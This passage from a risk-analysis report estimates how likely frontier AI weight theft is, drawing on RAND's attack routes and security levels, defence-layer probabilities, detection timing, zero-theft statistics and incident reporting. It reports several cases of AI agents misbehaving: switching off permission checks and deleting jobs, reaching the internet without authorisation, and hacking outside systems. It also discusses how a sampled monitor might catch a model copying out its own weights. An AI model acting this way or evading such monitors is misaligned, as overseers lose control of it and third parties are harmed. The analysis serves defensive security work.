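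Attempts on weights would probably rise by less than that. The victims Anthropic describes include an airline, an energy company and a French retail chain, and the thieves mostly wanted customer records and payment cards, which they know how to sell. Anthropic also chose these cases as the most notable it had found. States already have skilled staff, so AI may increase the number of operations they can run more than the difficulty of the targets they can reach. The Russian group automated much of its work and targeted more than 20 organisations.

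### Attackers who respond to defences

FAIR calculates loss frequency by multiplying attempt frequency by success probability, a method with a weakness that better data would not fix. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised a similar formula that American agencies used for terrorism. It calculated risk by multiplying threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) and consequence (the damage). Cox objected that terrorists choose their targets partly by vulnerability and consequence, so nobody can estimate threat separately and then multiply. Defenders who allocate their budgets by the resulting scores may protect the wrong things.

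Consider two developers with equally valuable weights and a state that attacks one of them each year. An attempt on developer A would succeed 30% of the time and an attempt on developer B 20% of the time, so the state always attacks A. If A improves its security and cuts its success probability to 15%, the state switches to B. A's expected thefts fall from 0.3 a year to zero, and B's rise from zero to 0.2. An analyst at A who multiplied the new success probability by the old rate of one attempt a year would have predicted a fall only to 0.15, underestimating the benefit to A and overlooking the harm to B. B's analyst had seen no attempts for years and so had no reason to expect a loss.

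Attackers also adapt without changing targets. The Russian group in Anthropic's account had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware and rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it. A state that finds a developer's network too well defended can bribe an employee or raise the operation from OC4 to OC5.

FAIR can account for this in its estimate of the probability that an attacker acts, but the analyst has to revise that estimate whenever the defences change. RAND's feasibility scores for each method of attack already include the attacker's willingness to use it, so multiplying them by an attempt frequency that also reflects willingness would count it twice.

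One reply to Cox is to leave out attempt frequency and make a conditional estimate, such as the chance that an OC4 operation would succeed if a state launched one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take this approach when they ask what protection a company would need against an adversary of a given capability. A developer can then calculate how frequent attempts must be for a security measure to pay for itself. Suppose a measure costs $10m a year and cuts the success probability of an OC4 attempt from 30% to 15%, and a theft would cost $1bn. The measure reduces the expected loss per attempt by $150m, so it pays for itself if attempts occur more often than once every 15 years. Deciding whether they do is easier than estimating the exact rate. A conditional estimate still has to allow for an attacker who changes methods.

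Insurers faced the same problem after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Modelling firms built catalogues of possible attacks, such as a truck bomb of a given size outside a given building, and used engineering methods to calculate the damage from each. They relied on expert judgement to estimate how often attacks would happen overall, and some used game theory to estimate how attackers would move from well-guarded targets to easier ones. The damage estimates were much more reliable than the frequency estimates. Insurers did not have to rely on the models alone, because Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, under which the federal government shares the largest losses. Weight theft is harder to model this way because it lacks the long record of past attacks that terrorism has.

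Game theory can also guide the choice of defences. In an attacker-defender game, the defender spends first, expecting the attacker to see the defences and pick the best remaining option. Suppose attackers could steal a developer's weights through the network with a 40% chance of success or through an insider with a 20% chance, and the developer can afford three measures, each of which halves one of these chances. If every past attempt came through the network, a developer that planned only from that record would put all three measures there and reduce the chance of success by that route to 5%. The attacker would then use an insider and succeed 20% of the time. Putting two measures on the network and one on insiders lowers both chances to 10%, which is the best the developer can do.

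Real defenders rarely know what the attacker wants, unlike the defender in the game. An analyst can instead put a range on the difference between the value of the weights and the value of the alternative. Suppose a state considers one attempt a year at a cost of $8m, and the difference is equally likely to lie anywhere between $50m and $150m. With a 10% chance of success, the state tries if the difference exceeds $80m. The probability of that is 70%, so the developer should expect 0.07 thefts a year. If better security lowers the chance of success to 7%, the difference must exceed about $114m. The probability of an attempt falls to 36%, and expected thefts fall to 0.025 a year. Cutting the chance of success by 30% therefore reduces expected thefts by 64%, because it also deters some attempts. If the range were $500m to $1.5bn, the state would try in either case, and expected thefts would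 fall by only 30%, in proportion to the chance of success.

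## How likely an attempt is to succeed

There are no confirmed thefts to count, so an analyst has to estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed from the ways an attacker could reach the weights and the chance that the developer notices in time. Most of the public material for this estimate comes from RAND's 2024 report, whose ratings are not probabilities of theft, although they look like them.

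### RAND's 38 routes

RAND listed 38 "attack vectors", or routes by which an attacker could get closer to a company's weights, and sorted them into nine categories.

| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw the company has not patched |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A deliberate backdoor in a security product |
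| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | A second, less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Tampering with machine-learning software the developer uses |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps |
| Physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | A vendor that holds sensitive information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Attackers have already used the vast majority of these routes against other targets. The breach of the password manager LastPass, for instance, began when attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. RAND also included a few routes without public evidence, if several experts testified that such attacks had happened in secret or if most of those who commented thought a new method was likely to work.

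The list is slightly too long for estimating weight theft, because it includes distillation and extraction through the public interface.

RAND scored each route for each of the five attacker classes, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility), and treated any score above 1 as feasible. Each score represents the rough likelihood that a single operation of that class could carry out the attack, which requires the target to have the weakness and the attacker to be able and willing to exploit it.

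An attack counts as successful if it only brings the attacker closer to the weights, so a high score does not mean that theft is likely. For example, an attacker who uses an engineer's stolen login to reach the right part of the network has succeeded, even if several obstacles remain. If a theft takes three such steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the whole operation succeeds 12.5% of the time, so treating 50% as the chance of theft would overestimate it by a factor of four.

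Two other features of the scores push them above the success probability of a typical attempt on a leading developer. First, the assumed victim is an average technology company with only basic security, except on routes that involve defeating a specific defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware. Second, each score describes whichever member of the attacker class is best at that attack. For OC3, this could be a criminal gang on one route and a disgruntled employee on another, so no single attacker has all the abilities reflected in the OC3 column.

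RAND also gave reasons to think the scores may be too low. Capable states probably have methods that outside experts don't know about, and most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. The scores also describe what was feasible in 2024, before AI agents could do much of an attacker's work. Because some of these biases raise the scores and others lower them, the scores can't be converted into success probabilities with a simple correction.

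### What the experts agreed on

RAND interviewed 32 experts: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, six people who worked on information security for governments, six prominent people in the security industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. Interviewees first gave their own estimates of feasibility. RAND then showed them draft scores and asked for corrections, and later held workshops where they could discuss the scores together.

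Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. An unchallenged score may reflect broad agreement, or few experts may have examined it closely. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the published scores are RAND's judgement of the central opinion. RAND also overruled experts who called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker if there was evidence that such attackers had carried it out.

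The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about what the less capable attackers, OC1 to OC3, can do. They disagreed far more about OC4 and OC5, and about methods that few attackers use, such as physical break-ins and the recruitment of employees. They disagreed especially about whether attackers could draw on a large stock of zero-days, which are software flaws still unknown to the software's maker. Most experts agreed that there was substantial uncertainty about attacks specific to AI.

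The experts disagreed most about states, the attackers most likely to defeat a well-defended company. Some of this disagreement probably arises because some experts know about secret attacks that others don't. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Someone who judges only from published cases would think such attacks are rarer and harder than they are.

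### Five levels of protection

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to match the five attacker classes. For each level, it listed the minimum measures it thought a company would need to stop attackers of that class. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | What the system should do | Independent layers | An example of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely thwart amateurs (OC1) | Not specified | Multifactor authentication |
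| SL2 | Likely thwart most opportunistic professionals (OC2) | Not specified | Weights kept only on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Likely thwart criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | 2 | Authorised users reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Likely thwart most standard operations by leading states (OC4) | 4 | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
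| SL5 | Plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by those states (OC5) | 8 | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, except for models in production use |

"Likely thwart" leaves the probability unspecified. If "likely" can mean anything from 60% to 95%, an SL3 system lets through between 5% and 40% of OC3 attempts, and expected thefts by that class vary by a factor of eight. The definition of SL4 adds a second vague word, "most". If a system has an 80% chance of stopping 80% of operations and otherwise stops none, it lets through 36% on average. With both figures at 95% it lets through about 10%, and with both at 60% it lets through 64%. RAND said only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most operations, and in 2024 it considered that level unattainable for the time being.

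The phrase "at SL3" can mean that a company has adopted the measures on RAND's list or that it can actually stop OC3 attackers. RAND warned that its lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company could adopt every measure but remain vulnerable because it configured one badly, and another could stop OC3 attackers with different measures. An attempt's chance of success depends directly on whether the company can stop the attackers, but a reviewer can far more easily check whether it has adopted the measures.

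Expert opinion does little to narrow the range of estimates for the higher security levels. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about details of SL3. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker to thinking no system would significantly hinder an OC5 operation. If an OC5 attacker targeted a developer at SL3, the first view might imply a 10% chance of success and the second nearly 100%. An analyst who gives weight to both views needs a range almost that wide.

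The experts agreed more on which measures belong at each level than on which are most effective. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls drastically, for example to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. They were just as divided on whether limiting the rate at which data can leave a system helps much. A developer deciding what to buy needs to know how much each measure lowers an attacker's chance of success, and a list of recommended measures doesn't include that information.

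### Several routes in

Suppose an analyst has somehow estimated the chance that each complete route, from the first break-in to the finished copy, would succeed. If an attacker can try *n* routes and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

where *p*₁ is the chance for the first route, and so on. With five routes that each have a 10% chance, the attacker succeeds 41% of the time. If the developer closes one of them completely, the figure falls only to 34%, but if it halves the chance on all five, the figure falls to 23%. RAND made the same point without numbers when it warned that more spending on one category of attack does not compensate for gaps in another.

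Small chances add up quickly over many routes. If each of RAND's 38 attack vectors were a complete route with a 2% chance of success, an attacker who tried them all would succeed 54% of the time. This figure is on the high side because most of the vectors are only steps in a route, and an attacker would rarely get through the whole list, since each failure may alert the developer.

The routes are not fully independent either. A company that is careless about passwords is probably careless about patches too. Without assuming independence, the chance that at least one route works is between the chance for the best single route and the sum of the chances for all of them. For the 38 routes, that range is 2% to 76%. Attackers with little time are nearer the lower end, because they can try only one or two routes, and a patient government is nearer the upper end.

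### Several layers of defence

An attacker needs only one open route but must get through every layer of defence on it. If each layer independently stops 70% of the attempts that reach it, 9% of attempts (30% × 30%) get through the two layers that RAND asks for at SL3. The four layers at SL4 let through 0.8%, and the eight at SL5 let through 0.007%, or about one attempt in 15,000.

These figures no longer hold if a single failure can open all the layers at once. The second row of this table uses an assumed 5% chance of such a failure.

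| Share of attempts that get through | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers fully independent | 9% | 0.8% | 0.007% |
| 5% chance of a shared failure | 13.6% | 5.8% | 5.0% |

At least 5% of attempts succeed however many layers the developer adds, because a shared failure defeats every layer at once. Going from four layers to eight lowers the success rate by less than one percentage point, whereas halving the chance of a shared failure lowers the four-layer rate from 5.8% to 3.3%.

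Shared failures are easy to overlook because the layers can look different. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the security blogger's commentary, lists ten controls the company uses to protect its weights. Three of them (hardware security keys, device authorisation and hourly re-authentication) check whether the right person is logging in on the right device. An employee who is entitled to log in would pass all three, so they offer almost no protection against an insider. The company also requires a second person to approve access to the weights, which is a real obstacle to an insider acting alone.

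Breaking one encryption method can also weaken every security layer that depends on it. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that the NSA warned on 2 December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems.

Differences in skill between attackers have a similar effect. Suppose half the attackers get past each layer 10% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. The average is still 30%, but four layers now let through 3.1% of attempts instead of the 0.8% calculated from that average, because almost everyone who gets through comes from the skilled half. With eight layers, the true figure is about 30 times the calculated one. Estimating each attacker class separately removes much of this error, though skill also varies within a class.

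Errors in the estimates for each layer also multiply. If an analyst knows only that each layer stops between 50% and 90% of attempts, two independent layers let through between 1% and 25% of attempts. Eight let through between 0.000001% and 0.4%, a roughly 400,000-fold range. Including the 5% chance of a shared failure narrows the range for eight layers to between 5.0% and 5.4%. Someone assessing a well-defended developer should therefore focus mostly on what could defeat several layers at once.

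### Getting out unnoticed

An attacker who reaches the weights still has to finish copying them before the developer notices. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models this stage by assuming that the attacker is already inside the server, that detection before the copying ends makes the theft fail, and that the chance of detection is the same every day. If that chance is *p* and the copying takes *T* days, the attacker succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*.

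| Daily chance of detection | 5 days needed | 30 days needed | 100 days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 97% | 90% |
| 1% | 95% | 74% | 37% |
| 5% | 77% | 21% | 0.6% |

The developer can lower the attacker's chances by watching more closely or by making the theft take longer. A theft's chance of success falls below 10% after about 230 days if the daily chance of detection is 1%, and after 45 days if it is 5%. The formula covers only the last stage, so the analyst has to multiply the result by the chance that the attacker reaches the weights. If that chance is 20% and the daily chance of detection is 1%, a theft that takes 100 days has about a 7% overall chance of success, and one that takes five days has a 19% chance.

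Nobody outside the developers has a good estimate of the daily chance that an intruder is detected. RAND's remark that most advanced intrusions last for years suggests it can be very low. If half of them go unnoticed for at least two years and the daily chance is constant, that chance is about 0.1%, and an attacker who needed 100 days would succeed roughly nine times in ten. The chance should be higher while a thief is copying terabytes of weights, but how much higher depends on whether anyone is monitoring that part of the network.

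Assuming that the daily chance of detection is the same in every case can understate an attacker's chance of success. If that chance is always 1%, an attacker who needs 100 days succeeds 37% of the time. Suppose instead there is an even chance that the developer's monitoring covers the attacker's path and detects 2% of such thefts each day, and an even chance that it does not cover the path at all. The average is still 1% a day, but the attacker succeeds 57% of the time because the monitoring cannot detect the theft in half the cases.

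The security blogger's commentary describes one such gap at Anthropic. An employee whose AI use the company was not logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs had disappeared. A thief who copied files from the same cluster would not have left such an obvious sign.

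The monitoring figures in the commentary are also relevant to the chance that a model could copy its own weights out. Anthropic's monitor checks a random 0.2% of one broad category of internal traffic, in which models use software tools. If an escape took 100 suspicious actions and the monitor sampled each one independently, it would check at least one of them 18% of the time. With 1,000 actions, this rises to 86%, though the monitor would still have to recognise the action as suspicious. Anthropic argues that a model planning such an escape would have to reason about it so much that the company would catch it at least once. However, Thezvi points out that models in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times before a retrospective review found it.

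### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers, including China's. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) has the same wording, while Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) puts both below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said on the record that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

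Anthropic disputed how the newspaper had characterised the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair objection to any precise rating, because outsiders cannot see most of the controls that separate SL3 from SL2, such as who may open a connection to the servers that hold the weights. But they could miss either good defences or an old copy of the weights on a badly protected machine, so the lack of access does not show that the rating is too low.

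The dispute matters less for state attackers, because Anthropic has conceded most of the point. According to the blogger's commentary, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report says that the company designed its protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several new zero-days in one attack. Its February report had much the same scope. The company added that no frontier developer, including itself, currently meets the higher standard. A company has little reason to understate its own security, so this is better evidence than an anonymous account of an outside review.

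The same statement also supports a rating slightly below SL3. A company at SL3 should be able to stop disgruntled employees, including those with some access to the weights. Anthropic's protections appear to reach SL3 against criminal gangs but fall short against at least some insiders. An estimate based on the rating should therefore give insiders a higher probability of success than gangs.

A single rating also doesn't show differences between controls. RAND lists hardware security keys under SL2, approval by more than one person under SL3, and a strict list of permitted programs under SL4. Anthropic's ten controls include the first two and one that resembles the third. Anthropic redacted caveats about six of the ten without identifying which six, so an outsider cannot tell how well any one control works.

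Protection can also vary between models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) listed controls against weight theft among the protections for Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. The older Sonnet 4 had less extensive protections. An attacker who wanted any recent model would have had a better chance than one who wanted the most capable, so an analyst should specify the target model.

Both companies are trying to improve their security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November 2026 that they were recruiting from American intelligence agencies, and RAND's requirements for SL4 include experience of dealing with such agencies. But Anthropic expects the problem to get harder, partly because it keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies and because AI is making attackers more capable faster than defences mature.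 A success probability estimated from a review in December 2026 could be out of date within months.

For a developer near SL3, a state's chance of success is the hardest figure to estimate. RAND found eight routes that are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that defends only against the lower classes does not need specific measures against these eight, although its general defences may still help. If each route gives a state an independent 3% chance of obtaining the weights, the chance that at least one succeeds is 22%. This rises to 57% if each route has a 10% chance, and to 94% if each has a 30% chance.

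That range is wide, but it spans only a factor of about four because no probability can exceed 100%. The number of OC4 attempts could easily be uncertain by a factor of ten, so for states it adds more uncertainty to the expected number of thefts than the success probability does. If the developer reached SL4 or SL5, a state would be less likely to succeed, but its chance of success would be harder to estimate because it would depend on rare shared failures that nobody has yet observed.

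## What a record without confirmed thefts can show

If an analyst's estimates of attempts and success probabilities are correct, multiplying them should give roughly the number of thefts that have happened. The obvious check is the public record, which contains no confirmed thefts. This rules out some of the highest estimates, but it is still compatible with a theft rate that would alarm any developer.

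### The record up to December 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, stated that there were no confirmed, publicly documented weight thefts as of December 2025. Nobody has publicly confirmed one since, although there were several break-ins at AI developers and the companies around them in 2026.

The group that reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April found the model partly by using details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic saw no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI.

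Criminals breached Fireworks, which provides AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers, twice in October. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that in the second breach, the criminals reached development machines through a cloud provider and took datasets and other AI-related data. That description could include weights. But Fireworks mostly runs openly available models and its customers' adaptations of them, so any weights it lost were probably not a frontier developer's.

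The incident most like espionage took place inside OpenAI. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), an engineer hid an encrypted recorder behind a television in an executive conference room around 28 September, and colleagues found it two days later. Prosecutors have charged the engineer with trying to intercept conversations. Tucker (2026) reports in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* that OpenAI said it had no indications "at this time" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights. The FBI was still investigating.

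### What zero thefts imply

Suppose five developers have each held valuable weights for four years without a known theft, for a total of 20 developer-years. If thefts follow a Poisson distribution with a rate of λ per developer per year, the chance of seeing none is e^(−20λ). At a rate of 15% a year, that chance is e^(−3), or about 5%, and it is smaller at any higher rate. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore 15% a year. A shortcut for finding this bound is to divide 3 by the number of developer-years, here 3/20.

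Lowering the bound to 1% a year would take 300 developer-years without a theft, or 60 years for five developers.

An upper bound is not a best guess. To get one, an analyst can use a Gamma-Poisson estimate, which starts with a prior belief about the rate and updates it with the record. The prior is a gamma distribution, and it acts like imaginary data: *a* thefts in *b* developer-years. After *k* real thefts in *T* real developer-years, the mean estimate is

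(*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *T*)

The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for assuming as little as possible, is equivalent to having observed half a theft in zero years. With no thefts in 20 developer-years, the mean estimate of the theft rate is 0.5/20, or 2.5% a year per developer.

That half a theft comes entirely from the prior. A flat prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible beforehand, is equivalent to adding one theft without adding any years of observation, and it doubles the estimate to 5%. With the Jeffreys prior, there is a 90% chance that the rate lies between 0.01% and 9.6% a year, a range whose upper end is almost a thousand times the lower.

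Both calculations treat the developers as independent, which they may not be. A state trying to steal frontier models would probably target several companies in one campaign. If each campaign succeeded against all five developers, the record would amount to four years without a campaign instead of 20 developer-years without a theft. The upper bound for each developer would then be 3/4, or 75% a year.

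### Thefts that stay hidden

The calculation so far assumes that every theft becomes public. If victims notice and disclose only half of thefts, the chance of a clean record is e^(−20 × 0.5 × λ), and the bound doubles to 30%. In general, the corrected figures are the original ones divided by the share of thefts that become public.

| Share of thefts that become public | 95% upper bound per developer | Mean with the Jeffreys prior |
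|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% a year | 2.5% a year |
| 50% | 30% a year | 5% a year |
| 10% | 1.5 thefts a year | 25% a year |

This share cannot be estimated from the record, because frequent hidden thefts and no thefts at all would produce the same record. Some evidence comes from the AI models that broke into other organisations' systems during security tests in 2026. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reported that two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered did not know about it until Anthropic told them. Three cases are far too few for a reliable rate, and are statistically compatible with victims noticing anywhere from 1% to 91% of intrusions.

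It is also unclear whether these cases overstate or understate how often a frontier developer would miss a theft. The models got in through weak passwords and services that required no login, so the victims were probably worse at detection than a frontier developer would be. But the models mistook the systems for part of the exercise and had little reason to hide, while a spy would try hard to avoid detection.

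Frontier developers can miss incidents too. *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI did not notice its own agent had spent days hacking Hugging Face. Anthropic found its three incidents only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its old test transcripts.

Companies also keep quiet about breaches they know of. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took employees' discussions of new AI technology. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public learned of the breach only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024. More recently, the security firm Irregular was involved in the tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real systems. It declined to say whether any other clients had had the same problem (Martin, 2026, *Irregular,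 firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

If developers noticed 60% of thefts and disclosed half of those, 30% would become public and the upper bound would be 50% a year.

Even so, the record can show that estimates are inconsistent with each other. The earlier illustrative ranges for leading states were 3 to 30 attempts a year on the whole industry, each with a 22% to 94% chance of success. These imply between 0.7 and 28 thefts a year. At the low end, four years would produce 2.6 thefts on average, and the chance of having none on record would be 7% if every theft became public. At the high end, there would have been about 113 thefts over the same period, and at least one would very probably be on record unless fewer than 3% became public. Anyone who accepts the high figures must therefore believe that nearly all thefts stay secret. It seems more likely that states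 make fewer attempts or fail more often than those figures imply.

### Why past years may not represent future ones

The calculation also counts all 20 developer-years equally, although a year in which few people wanted a developer's weights is weak evidence about a year in which many do. A model from early 2023 was a less valuable target than the best models of 2026. After the arrest at OpenAI, the FBI director called protecting American superintelligence technology one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. AI has also made attackers more productive, and developers have strengthened their defences.

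The upper bound depends heavily on how the theft rate has changed over time. If the rate has doubled every year, the first of the four years counts for an eighth as much as the latest, the second for a quarter and the third for half, so the 20 developer-years are equivalent to about 9.4 at the latest rate. The upper bound then becomes 32% for the latest year and 64% for the next. If better defences have instead halved the rate every year, the upper bound is 4% for the latest year and 2% for the next.

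The two forecasts for next year differ by a factor of 32, and there are no confirmed thefts to show which trend is right. A rising rate seems more plausible, since the weights have become more valuable and Anthropic expects attackers to improve faster than defences. But nobody has measured a doubling, and one large improvement in security could end the rise.

### Borrowing from similar cases

Analysts who have no record of one kind of event often use a reference class, which is a set of comparable past events. For weight theft, the obvious candidates are state break-ins at technology companies, the 2023 breach at OpenAI, and thefts of AI trade secrets by employees.

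| Case | What the intruder reached | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Aurora, 2009 | Google's intellectual property | Up to about 6 months |
| SolarWinds, 2019–2020 | Networks of government agencies and companies, including some Microsoft source code | About 9 months after the first infected updates |
| Microsoft email breach, 2023 | Email of about 22 organisations | About 1 month |
| Microsoft email breach, discovered January 2024 | Executives' email and later some source code | About 7 weeks |
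| OpenAI's internal messages, 2023 | Employees' discussions | A few months at most |
| Linwei Ding at Google, 2022–2023 | Files on AI chips and the software that runs them | About 19 months after the first upload |

These times are probably shorter than is typical, because they exclude intrusions that nobody has found. Recent years are affected most, since a theft in 2025 that takes three years to discover will not appear until 2028. Delay also makes the absence of confirmed thefts weaker evidence. If every weight theft took 19 months to surface, as Ding's copying did, only the first 29 months of the four years would count, and the upper bound would rise from 15% to 25%.

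**State break-ins at technology companies** help estimate how often government hackers get into large companies with experienced security teams. In January 2010, Google announced that hackers had stolen some of its intellectual property in an attack from China that also targeted at least 20 other large companies. Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network management software, and around 18,000 customers installed them. Russian hackers also stole Microsoft executives' email after guessing the password of an old test account.

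The class overstates the risk to weights in two respects. Copying some email is much easier than removing terabytes of weights unnoticed, and many of the hackers wanted information about Microsoft's customers, not its technology. But the class leaves out every intrusion that nobody discovered or announced, which makes the risk look too low.

In the 2023 Microsoft breach, the theft of a signing key was closer to weight theft than the theft of email was. Chinese hackers used Microsoft's key to forge logins, and an official US review found that the company did not know how or when they had obtained it. Microsoft learned of the intrusion from the State Department, one of the victims. It discovered the theft of this small, extremely valuable file only because the hackers used it. A state that ran stolen weights on its own computers might never expose the theft in this way.

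The breach at OpenAI involved a frontier AI developer, but it is a single event. According to 21CTO's *Did a Hacker Breach OpenAI's Internal AI Discussions?*, which summarises a New York Times report, the hacker did not reach OpenAI's core code. The breach is therefore some evidence about the theft of know-how, but very little about how well OpenAI protected its weights.

Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied text from the company's files into a notes application, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google discovered the uploads in December 2023, and a jury convicted Ding in January 2026. The case shows that an employee can take valuable AI secrets for a year without the company noticing. But the method would not work for model weights, which are far too large to copy through a notes application.

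Calculating yearly rates from these cases requires a denominator as well as a count. For the denominator, the table below uses the same 20 developer-years as before, except in the first and fourth rows.

| Reference class | Events and exposure | Implied rate per developer |
|---|---|---|
| Employee takes AI secrets, counted per employee | 1 in about 720,000 employee-years, applied to 500 people with access | 0.07% a year |
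| Confirmed weight theft | 0 in 20 developer-years, with the Jeffreys prior | 2.5% a year |
| Employee takes AI secrets, counted per company | 1 in 20 developer-years | 5% a year |
| State break-in at Google or Microsoft, 2009–2026 | 4 in 36 company-years | 11% a year |
| Any known breach at a leading AI developer | 4 in 20 developer-years | 20% a year |

The four breaches in the last row are the 2023 hack of OpenAI, Ding's copying, Hacktron's break-in and the alleged recording at OpenAI. The rate rises almost 300-fold from the first row to the last.

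The two rows about employees rest on the same case. The lower figure averages that case over the roughly 180,000 people who worked for Google's parent company in each of four years, most of whom never had access to such files. If only 5,000 of them did, the rate for 500 people with access would be 2.5% a year instead of 0.07%. The fourth row includes Google and Microsoft because of their famous break-ins, and adding similar companies with no known intrusions would lower its rate.

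The last row is best read as a rough minimum for how often somebody gets past at least one of a developer's defences, since it includes only breaches that became public. None of the rows measures the rate of weight theft. To estimate that rate from the last row, an analyst would need to know what share of such breaches would end with a copy of the weights, and none of the four public breaches did.

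### What better reporting could add

More complete reporting would let analysts count more of the thefts that happen. Even confidential reports to a government body would help. In the example where developers notice 60% of thefts and disclose half of those, requiring them to report every theft they notice would lower the upper bound from 50% to 25% a year, provided that there were still no thefts on record. The remaining uncertainty would come from thefts that nobody notices.

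Current law provides only part of what is needed. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models from theft and to report serious incidents without undue delay. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the accompanying code of practice calls for measures against insiders and against models that copy themselves out. The code, which is voluntary, sets a five-day deadline for a first report on a serious security breach, including the theft of weights.

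California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But the theft of weights qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a government copied a model and used it for research without injuring anyone, that part of the law would not require a report. American securities rules, which apply only to listed companies, are broader in one way. They require disclosure of any cyber incident that matters to investors, within four business days of the company deciding that it does.

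Reports of near misses would provide much more data than reports of thefts. Aviation has used this approach since 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential reports from pilots and others about mistakes and dangerous situations that had not ended in a crash. People who report promptly get some protection from penalties, which makes them more willing to admit errors.

OpenAI's experience suggests that AI developers would have plenty to report. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team saw agents going online without permission a month before on-call staff decided they did not need to stop a test. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

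Near misses improve an estimate of the theft rate only when there is also evidence of how often the last layer of defence around the weights fails. Suppose developers report that attackers reached that layer 12 times in 20 developer-years, or 0.6 times a year, and never got through. Without such evidence, the estimated theft rate stays at about 2.5% a year. If hired testers got through the same layer in 2 of 40 attempts, or 5%, the estimate becomes 0.6 × 5%, or 3% a year. The estimate barely changes, but its 90% range now spans a factor of roughly ten instead of a thousand.

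For this to work, the testers would have to be about as capable as the attackers, and developers would have to agree on what counts as a near miss. A developer that watches its systems closely will report more near misses than a careless one, so regulators would discourage the reporting they need if they treated a high count as a sign of poor security.

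## Expert judgement and forecasts in place of data

When risk analysts lack data on how often an event happens, they often ask specialists how likely it is. Engineers did this for nuclear reactors in the 1970s, when the industry was too young to have much record of serious accidents. For weight theft, the specialists would include security engineers, former intelligence officers and people who study criminal hackers. Analysts need to question them carefully, because people tend to be too confident in probabilities they give off the top of their heads.

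### How expert elicitation works

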